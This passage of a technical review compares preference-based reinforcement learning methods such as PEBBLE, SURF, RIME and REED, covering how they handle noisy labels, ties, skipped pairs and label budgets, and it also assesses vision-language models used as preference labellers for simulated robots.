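SURF, RUNE and MRN all did worse than PEBBLE on every task. We would expect this of SURF if pseudo-labels spread errors, but RUNE and MRN create no pseudo-labels. Hu and colleagues had also found that SURF did worse than PEBBLE on several tasks even with a perfect teacher. The best evidence against pseudo-labels comes from the walker and cheetah tasks, where SURF did much worse than all the other methods. On the manipulation tasks it did about as well as RUNE and MRN, so something other than pseudo-labels may explain its results there. Cheng and colleagues conclude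 that methods built to need few labels rely too much on those labels being right.

### When people disagree

Some disagreement isn't error. If people prefer a smooth gait to a jerky one 70% of the time, the correct reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. Training on real labels keeps the model's gap near that value, because the 30% that favour the jerky gait add more to the loss as the gap grows.

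Disagreement among real labels limits the reward gap that the model learns, but a pseudo-label of 1 includes no disagreement. Suppose half the loss for this pair comes from real labels, 70% of which favour the smooth gait, and half from pseudo-labels that all favour it. If $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the smooth gait is preferred, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is proportional to $(p-0.7)+(p-1)$, which is zero at $p=0.85$. The reward gap therefore settles at 1.73, about twice its correct size.

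This can make the agent give up more speed for a smooth gait, even though it doesn't change which gait scores higher. Suppose people also prefer fast walking to slow walking 77% of the time, a reward gap of 1.2. If the two rewards add up, fast and jerky walking should beat slow and smooth walking by 0.35. Once pseudo-labels have inflated the value of smoothness to 1.73, slow and smooth walking wins by 0.53.

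A threshold of 0.99 prevents this if the model has learned to predict 70%, because the pair never passes. But the model needs several answers about similar pairs to learn that. With only one answer, the cross-entropy loss doesn't stop the prediction from rising past 0.99, and there is a 30% chance that the answer came from the minority. If both happen, the pair passes the threshold and pseudo-labels spread the minority's view to similar pairs. A contradicting label would correct this quickly if someone gave one.

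A high confidence threshold helps stop pseudo-labels from turning real uncertainty into a firm preference when labels are plentiful. It helps much less when labels are scarce, which is when pseudo-labels are supposed to be useful. Park and colleagues' threshold experiments couldn't detect this problem because their perfect teacher always gave consistent answers. Probabilistic pseudo-labels, like STRAPPER's, would keep a prediction of 0.7 at 0.7, although STRAPPER's peer regularisation then pushes the prediction towards certainty.

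### RIME and suspect labels

RIME checks the teacher's labels against the reward model's predictions. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. A label that still has a high loss after some training is therefore more likely to be wrong.

The method needs to decide how high is too high. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, so the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. Reversing one of those labels leaves a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

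$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.31, correct labels have a predicted probability of at least 0.73, and a wrong label has a loss of at least 1.31. RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update, and adds a tolerance:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\log\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+\beta_t\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the labels' losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The tolerance protects correct labels about new behaviour, which the model may not yet predict well. With $\rho=0.31$ and $s=0.5$, RIME at first keeps any label to which the model gives a probability above about 6%, and later any above 16%. It drops labels below that threshold, except those under 0.1%, which it reverses and uses for training.

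As in ROVED, a reversed label is in effect the reward model's own pseudo-label. It has the same weakness, because RIME cannot distinguish the teacher's mistakes from the reward model's. Suppose the model wrongly scores a diving slide 5 points above a steady walk. A correct label preferring the walk then has a loss of 5, and RIME drops it. If the gap is 7 points, RIME reverses the label and trains the model to prefer the dive.

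RIME's bound guarantees that every wrong label has a higher loss than every correct one only if $\rho$, the maximum loss of a correct label, is below $\log 2$. This assumes that the model already ranks every correctly labelled pair the right way.

RIME is therefore designed to start with a better reward model. After its exploration phase, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the critic, and its reward model still has random weights. RIME trains the reward model during this phase to predict the exploration reward, scaled to between −1 and 1, and then keeps both the policy and the critic. This warm start uses unlabelled transitions, but the resulting model initially gives higher rewards to unfamiliar states. That is nearly the opposite of SDP's initial reward, which gives random behaviour the minimum.

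### Results by error rate

In most of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues raised the label budget along with the error rate, which masks some of the harm the errors cause. One experiment, with five runs per setting, kept RIME's budget fixed for the three middle columns of this table. The last column shows results with twice that budget.

| Task | Labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, double labels |
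|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | not reported |

RIME coped with 20% errors but not with 30%. A rough calculation suggests why the decline is so steep. Random reversals at rate $\epsilon$ multiply the average signal in the labels by $1-2\epsilon$, so averaging out the noise takes about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many labels as it would without errors. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. Going from 10% to 30% errors should therefore require four times the labels, which is consistent with the fact that doubling them recovered only part of the loss.

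The ablations support the idea that the filter needs a good starting model. On the walker with 10% errors, PEBBLE scored 749. Filtering and reversing labels without the warm start lowered the score to 688, while the full method scored 909. On Button Press with 30% errors and 20,000 labels, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time. Dropping suspect labels after a warm start raised this to 51%, and also reversing the most suspect ones raised it to 80%.

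A simpler method came close to RIME on two tasks. It drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss, up to 30%. When 30% of the labels were wrong, it earned 295 on the quadruped, compared with RIME's 301, and succeeded on Button Press 74% of the time, compared with RIME's 80%. But its limit happened to equal the true error rate, which someone with human labels wouldn't know.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to train a one-legged hopper to do backflips. With 100 of their labels, RIME learned to do several in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted an expert's hand-written backflip reward. By the calculation above, if those had been random reversals, the 100 labels would have been worth about four correct ones, and RIME had already failed with far more labels when 30% were reversed. The students' disagreements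 with the reward were therefore probably mostly on close pairs, or reflected a different and reasonable idea of a good backflip. A human "error rate" of 40% may do much less harm than the same rate from a scripted teacher.

### Do unlabelled data correct errors?

Kang and colleagues claim, based on experiments on the walker task, that unlabelled segments can remove noise from preferences. They made the scripted teacher progressively noisier and compared STRAPPER with PEBBLE and three other semi-supervised methods. STRAPPER's scores were the highest and the most stable. When they also reduced the number of labels, the shortage hurt PEBBLE more than the noise did, while STRAPPER still did well with few labels and a lot of noise.

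The comparison doesn't support that explanation well. The three other semi-supervised methods also trained on unlabelled segments but were unstable under noise. STRAPPER's advantage could come from peer regularisation instead. Testing PEBBLE with peer regularisation and no unlabelled data would separate the two effects, but Kang and colleagues don't report such a test. The result also fits poorly with the harm peer regularisation did in locomotion when labels were clean.

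REED provides a better test because Metcalf and colleagues ran it with all six kinds of teacher and published the results. If unlabelled transitions only add information, REED should raise scores with every teacher, but its scores should fall as much as PEBBLE's when labels are wrong. If the transitions also correct errors, REED's scores should fall less. The table gives mean normalised returns over ten runs.

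| Task and labels | Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| | Contrastive REED | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah, 500 | PEBBLE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| | Contrastive REED | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Quadruped, 500 | PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
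| | Contrastive REED | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| | New network alone | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| | Contrastive REED | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On the walker, reversed labels lowered REED's score by 0.09 and PEBBLE's by 0.13, which is slight evidence that REED protects against wrong labels. On the quadruped, they lowered REED's score by 0.46 and PEBBLE's by only 0.08, though PEBBLE started from a much lower score. On the cheetah, REED with reversed labels did worse than PEBBLE. On Button Press, REED's score fell only a little, but so did the score of its reward network without the dynamics task, so the unlabelled transitions don't explain the robustness there.

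Metcalf and colleagues write that REED's benefits are especially large when labels are wrong. This is true of Button Press and of the walker with 500 labels, but not of the quadruped or of the walker with 50 labels. In that last case, REED's advantage over PEBBLE was 0.41 with the perfect teacher and 0.22 with the Mistake teacher.

More labels didn't help much on the quadruped either. With the Mistake teacher, raising the budget from 500 to 2,000 labels lifted PEBBLE only from 0.48 to 0.55, a much smaller gain than with the perfect teacher. Contrastive REED rose from 0.64 to 0.70, while REED with distillation fell from 0.58 to 0.47, below PEBBLE.

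These results suggest that unlabelled transitions mostly add information. The dynamics task never uses preference labels, so reversed labels can't corrupt it, but the reward layer still learns from those labels which outcomes are good. Robustness doesn't require unlabelled data, since SARA held up well under reversed labels while learning its reward only from labelled segments.

Pseudo-labels don't appear to offer any more protection. Metcalf and colleagues report averages of 0.54 for SURF, which uses pseudo-labels, 0.53 for PEBBLE and 0.68 for contrastive REED, across tasks, budgets and four kinds of teacher (Oracle, Mistake, Stoc and Equal).

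### What an "equal" answer does

Under PEBBLE's cross-entropy loss, an "equal" answer trains the reward model to make the summed rewards of the two segments equal. Some methods that add other losses don't use "equal" answers.

| Method | Effect of an "equal" answer |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE, REED | Pulls the two summed rewards together |
| SURF | The same for the teacher's ties, but its own pseudo-labels are never ties |
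| Verma and colleagues | Affects only the cross-entropy loss, because the triplet loss needs a winner and a loser |
| SARA | Puts both segments in the preferred set and in the rejected set |
| RIME | Passes through the usual filter, but reversing a tie leaves it unchanged |

Ties seem to be useful. On the quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from the perfect teacher. The runs vary a lot, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with PEBBLE (returns of 743 for Equal, 776 for Skip and 620 for the perfect teacher), as did Metcalf and colleagues. This is probably because the perfect teacher picks a winner even when two returns differ by a hundredth of a point. Cross-entropy then keeps widening the gap between the predicted returns, which should be almost zero, whereas an "equal" answer stops it from growing.

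Whether an unclear pair is worth asking about depends partly on whether the teacher can answer "equal". With 2,000 queries on the quadruped, Lee and colleagues' agent received more "equal" answers when it chose uncertain pairs than when it used other selection rules, but it still achieved higher returns. CLARIFY, by contrast, avoids pairs that people find hard to compare. The two findings are compatible because CLARIFY's simulated teacher skips close pairs, so its reward model learns nothing from them.

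### Why skipped pairs are not a random sample

B-Pref's Skip teacher declines to label a pair only when both segments are poor. Skipping pairs at random would only make the sample smaller, but this rule removes every comparison between two bad attempts, such as a walker that gets halfway up before falling and one that lies still. An agent needs those comparisons at the start of training. The threshold for "poor" also rises with the policy's average return, so the teacher later skips pairs it would have labelled early on.

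As a result, a method can fit all its labels and still assign arbitrary rewards to poor behaviour. This may not affect the current agent, which has mostly stopped behaving that way, and that could be why Skip did so well in the experiments. But a new agent would have to go through poor behaviour as it learns, so skipping poor pairs could cause the failure that McKinney and colleagues found when most labels covered good behaviour.

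Pseudo-labels are not a safe replacement for the preferences missing when a teacher skips a comparison. SURF can confidently label a pair of poor segments based only on comparisons involving better behaviour. The triplet loss would do worse if it counted skipped segments as unlabelled, because it would treat segments the teacher thought too poor to compare as preferred behaviour.

A skip is informative because it means even the better segment falls below the teacher's standard. PEBBLE, SURF and REED don't use this information, but a reward model could be trained to keep both segments' summed rewards below a threshold, much as SDP pushes the reward for random behaviour towards the minimum.

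Results for "skipping" are also hard to compare between papers, because they use the word for three different rules. B-Pref's formula skips pairs in which both segments are poor, although Lee and colleagues describe the skipped pairs as similar when they discuss their results. CLARIFY's teacher skips pairs with similar returns, whether good or bad. Metcalf and colleagues describe a teacher that discards a random 10% of queries. If their description is accurate, their Skip results show only that PEBBLE and REED still work with 450 labels instead of 500.

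## How many preference labels do these methods save?

A claim that a method saves labels can rest on any of three measurements: how many labels the method needs to reach a set score, what score it reaches with a set number of labels, or how many environment steps the agent needs to reach a set score. The third measures robot or simulator time and doesn't count labels.

The three can disagree. Suppose two methods reach these final scores:

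| Labels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Method A needs half as many labels as B to reach 0.80, but B does much better when both have 100 labels. If both have 400 labels and B reaches 0.80 after 500,000 steps while A takes 900,000, then B also needs fewer steps. Either method could truthfully be called more efficient, depending on the measure.

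Published claims often treat one measurement as evidence of another. Bai and colleagues present STAR's score, 34.8% higher than the best earlier method's, as a gain in feedback efficiency, though it doesn't show how many labels STAR would need to match that method. They also claim that STAR needs less feedback, citing a building task on which it passed PEBBLE's average after 30% of the samples, which apparently means environment steps rather than labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares methods on each Meta-World task at the first step where any preference-based method reaches a 100% success rate in eight of its ten runs, so a method that would have caught up soon afterwards looks like a failure.

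Metcalf and colleagues' normalised return averages an agent's score over the whole of training, so it depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it ends up scoring. An agent that scores 0.8 throughout gets 0.8, while one that scores 0.4 for the first 40% of training and 1.0 from then on gets 0.76, although it ends up better.

The amount of human work per label also varies between methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests a method that learns from ratings of single trajectories against PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which learn from comparisons of two trajectories. It counts one rating or one comparison as one unit of feedback. The paper points out that a person therefore has to assess twice as many trajectories for the comparison methods, given the same number of units.

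### Five methods with the same labels

The best like-for-like comparison comes from Metcalf and colleagues, who gave several methods the same label budgets and a perfect scripted teacher, with ten runs each. Two of the methods, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), don't create pseudo-labels or learn dynamics. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on which the reward models disagree, which saves labels if the teacher then judges that behaviour. MRN updates the critic on the current predicted rewards, then adjusts the reward model so that the updated critic agrees better with the teacher's labels. Metcalf and colleagues caution that this might let the policy bias the reward it learns from.

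The table gives means and standard deviations as published.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF | MRN | Contrastive REED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.62 ± 0.22 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.76 ± 0.20 | 0.78 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 0.90 ± 0.17 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.48 ± 0.19 | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.31 ± 0.18 |
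| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 1.10 ± 0.20 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.10 ± 0.21 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.70 ± 0.28 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.61 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.94 ± 0.21 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.22 ± 0.10 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.35 ± 0.15 | 0.49 ± 0.25 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.68 ± 0.29 | 0.59 ± 0.27 | 0.65 ± 0.27 |
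| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.13 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.48 ± 0.26 | 0.28 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.23 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The published table seems to have swapped the two quadruped scores with 50 labels, which probably explains MRN's second place. Swapping them back raises REED's mean to 0.69 and lowers MRN's to 0.52, behind SURF.

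Many of the spreads overlap, but they describe variation between single runs, and the standard error of a ten-run mean is about a third as large. SURF leads PEBBLE by at least two standard errors in five of the ten settings and trails by that much in one, the cheetah with 500 labels. In the other four, the difference is smaller than two standard errors. REED clearly beats SURF on the quadruped with both label budgets and on the cheetah with 500 labels, but not clearly on any of the manipulation tasks.

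These scores are at a fixed budget, but they can be roughly converted into numbers of labels, which the paper does not do. On walker, PEBBLE's score rises from 0.21 with 50 labels to 0.74 with 500. If the score grows linearly with the logarithm of the budget, PEBBLE should score 0.58 with 250 labels, and it actually scored 0.59. On the same line, PEBBLE would need about 155 labels to reach the 0.47 that SURF reached with 50. The next table repeats this calculation for the smaller budget on each task, with the two quadruped scores swapped back.

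| Task and budget | RUNE | SURF | MRN | Contrastive REED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, 50 | 55 | 155 | 105 | 300 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 110 | 180 | under 50 | over 500 |
| Cheetah, 50 | under 50 | 120 | 55 | 240 |
| Button Press, 2,500 | under 2,500 | 2,900 | under 2,500 | 4,400 |
| Sweep Into, 2,500 | 2,800 | 7,300 | 5,300 | 4,700 |

PEBBLE needs between 1.2 and 3.6 times as many labels as SURF to reach the same score, which is less than the factor of about six in SURF's headline result. Compared with REED, PEBBLE needs roughly five times as many labels or more in locomotion and a little under twice as many in manipulation. Noise in the scores carries over into these estimates, and the quadruped row is the least reliable because PEBBLE improves so slowly there.

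The savings also don't extend to larger label budgets. SURF scored 0.55 on the cheetah task with 50 labels and only 0.56 with 500, a score PEBBLE would need only about 130 labels to reach. Something other than a shortage of labels evidently limited SURF's score, perhaps its pseudo-labels or settings that didn't suit the task.

Metcalf and colleagues, who designed REED, ran the competing methods with the settings from the original papers instead of tuning them. They write that every queried segment had 50 steps, but SURF's published settings crop 45 to 55 steps out of 60, so it is unclear how they ran the cropping. The label counts also don't include the extra computing time REED takes.

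### Do the gains hold in later experiments?

SURF's label savings don't hold reliably. Bai and colleagues reran it on six tasks, with five runs each and 100 to 4,000 labels. PEBBLE averaged 0.53 of the score that soft actor-critic reached when trained on the true reward, SURF 0.43 and MRN 0.70. SURF trailed PEBBLE in both locomotion and manipulation. Two of the team had also designed MRN, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour PEBBLE over SURF. They used the same learning rate, batch size and network for every method, which may have suited some methods better than others.

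Other teams' results for SURF are mixed. It outperformed PEBBLE on the quadruped in Muslimani and Taylor's runs, and Ghosh and colleagues saw moderate gains on Meta-World, but Hu and colleagues found it behind on six of nine tasks. SURF may still help on a particular task, but its benefit is too inconsistent to plan a label budget around.

REED has had less outside testing. It isn't a baseline in the work of Bai and colleagues or Driss and colleagues, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, or in *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing queries and guiding exploration. The evidence for its larger savings therefore still comes mainly from its designers' experiments.

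The number of runs limits how small a difference these comparisons can detect. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is typical of the table above, a difference between two methods has to be about 0.16 to reach two standard errors with ten runs each, 0.23 with five and 0.29 with three. Many of the reported gaps are smaller than that. The tasks also overlap heavily from paper to paper, so a method could do well by suiting the walker, the quadruped and a few Meta-World tasks. The timing of queries matters too. When *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested the older methods with its own feedback schedule, their performance dropped.

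### What changes with real people?

Nearly all these labels came from programs. *SENIOR* describes its scripted teacher as setting an upper limit on performance, because its answers always follow the true reward. The experiments with people are small:

| Work | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | Human labels were half to fully as efficient as scripted ones, and better on the "ant" |
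| Muslimani and Taylor | 16 people, two simple control tasks, 40 or 48 labels each | SDP still beat PEBBLE |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five students, hopper backflips, 100 labels | RIME beat PEBBLE, though almost 40% of labels contradicted the hand-written reward |
| Mu and colleagues | Walker, 100 queries per run, answered by the authors | CLARIFY beat OPRL |
| VOTP | Seven offline datasets | The average score fell from 78.6 to 75.5 with human labels |
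| Bai and colleagues | Marching, prowling, a backflip and a high jump, 50 queries each | The robots learned the skills, but there are no scores or comparisons |

People contradicted the reference reward far more often than B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which does so 10% of the time. Most of the agents still learned, probably because many of the contradictions were on pairs of segments with similar reference rewards.

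SDP, RIME and CLARIFY all use unlabelled behaviour, and each beat a baseline that used it less or not at all. But these tests used only one label budget per task, so they show better results from the same number of labels and don't measure how many labels the methods save. The main SURF and REED experiments used no human labels.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, the roughly 250 labels that REED is estimated to save on the walker would take a person 12 to 21 minutes. Ten thousand labels for a manipulation task would take 8 to 14 hours, so a saving would matter much more there, but the evidence for it is weaker.

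### Vision-language models as teachers

Needing fewer labels may matter less if a machine can provide them. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, gives a vision-language model two images of the agent's behaviour and a written description of the task. The model first describes how the images differ, then picks the one that better fits the task. An ordinary reward model then learns from these choices.

Preference labels from a vision-language model are useful but often wrong. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemini compare 10,000 pairs of clips for each of four Meta-World tasks, with three frames per clip. Between 69% and 81% of its preferences agreed with the true reward. Policies trained directly on these preferences succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% for policies trained on correct labels and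 52% for policies that imitated the data. Gemini's labels gave about two-thirds of the improvement over imitation that correct labels gave. This fraction may be slightly too high, because Luu and colleagues chose the best training settings for each task from the same results.

Enough labels can make up for random errors. By the calculation used for RIME, 10,000 labels with 30% errors are worth about 1,600 correct ones. But some machine errors are systematic. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models chose the second image in at least 80% of their labels on all four Meta-World tasks. If the better image comes first half the time, a labeller with this bias can be right at most 70% of the time. Repeating each query with the images swapped reveals the bias but doubles the number of queries.

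*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) guards against such errors by asking GPT-4o several times with the order shuffled. Some queries show it key frames, and others give it the states and actions as text. Weighted logical rules then combine the answers. They give more weight to the visual judgement when the clips look different and to the text judgement when their motion differs. On eight tasks with five runs each, PRIMT came close to PEBBLE with a scripted teacher and beat it on two. But PRIMT also trained on trajectories written by the language model, which the scripted version didn't have, so the result doesn't show that its labels were as good as the scripted ones. Giving GPT-4o the images and text together, without the rules for combining answers, worked poorly.

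Newer models haven't removed the problem. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost 2026 model, with its reasoning switched off. They asked it to rank three, four or five images at once and trained the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as repeatedly picking the best image left:

$$P[\sigma^{(1)}\succ\dots\succ\sigma^{(K)}]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}.$$

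If three images have predicted rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. The first factor is the probability that the first image ranks above the other two, and the second is the probability that the second image ranks above the third. With two images, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking five images in one call gives ten pairwise comparisons.

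The table shows average success over five runs, using the best of the three ranking sizes for each task. The oracle had access to the true reward.

| Task | Rankings | Pairs, one call each | RL-VLM-F, two calls per pair | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drawer Open | 86% | 89% | 92% | 86% |
| Door Close | 54% | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| Button Press | 41% | 38% | 28% | 88% |
| Model calls per run | 728 | 728 | 1,456 | |

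The machine labels were good enough for the drawer task, but left a large gap with the oracle on the other two tasks. If the oracle trained directly on the true reward, some of that gap could come from having so few labels. PEBBLE also struggled on Button Press with 2,500 correct labels. Neither RL-VLM-F's second call per pair nor the Plackett–Luce formula brought a clear benefit. In nine comparisons between the formula and a version that split the same rankings into pairs, no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

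Asking for only one three-image ranking per round reduced the calls to 182, but success on the drawer task fell to 49%. In a small test with three runs, choosing images from different stages of the task raised success from 27% to 93% with the same 182 calls. Choosing queries carefully may therefore save machine labels too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also select their queries in *SPEAR*, because each query is expensive and vision-language models often give no preference on hard comparisons. Their method queries only pairs the model can distinguish and uses rewards from the model to guide early exploration. They report an average success rate of 88.9%, 23.3 percentage points above their baselines.

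Machine labels also take time and money. Gemini took about ten hours to make 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each. That is about as fast as a person, but it saves people the work. Wang and colleagues list cost as a limitation of PRIMT. Switching to the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94% but lowered performance by 16% to 26%. Katkuri and colleagues found that a still smaller open model, with 8 billion parameters, produced no successful policies on a simple reaching task.

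These experiments still required much human work. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions, make the robot transparent so it didn't block the view, and avoid grasping tasks, which the models judged badly. They also wrote the task descriptions, which for Button Press included an instruction to compare the visible length of the button's shaft. Written descriptions work when success is visible and easy to put into words. They are much harder to write for a comfortable handover or a natural gait, which a person may recognise without being able to describe.

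Checking a machine teacher also requires human labels. The accuracy figures above come from simulators with a known reward, but a new task has no known reward to check against. To measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, a person would have to label more than 300 pairs, several times the 50 labels REED used to train a walker.
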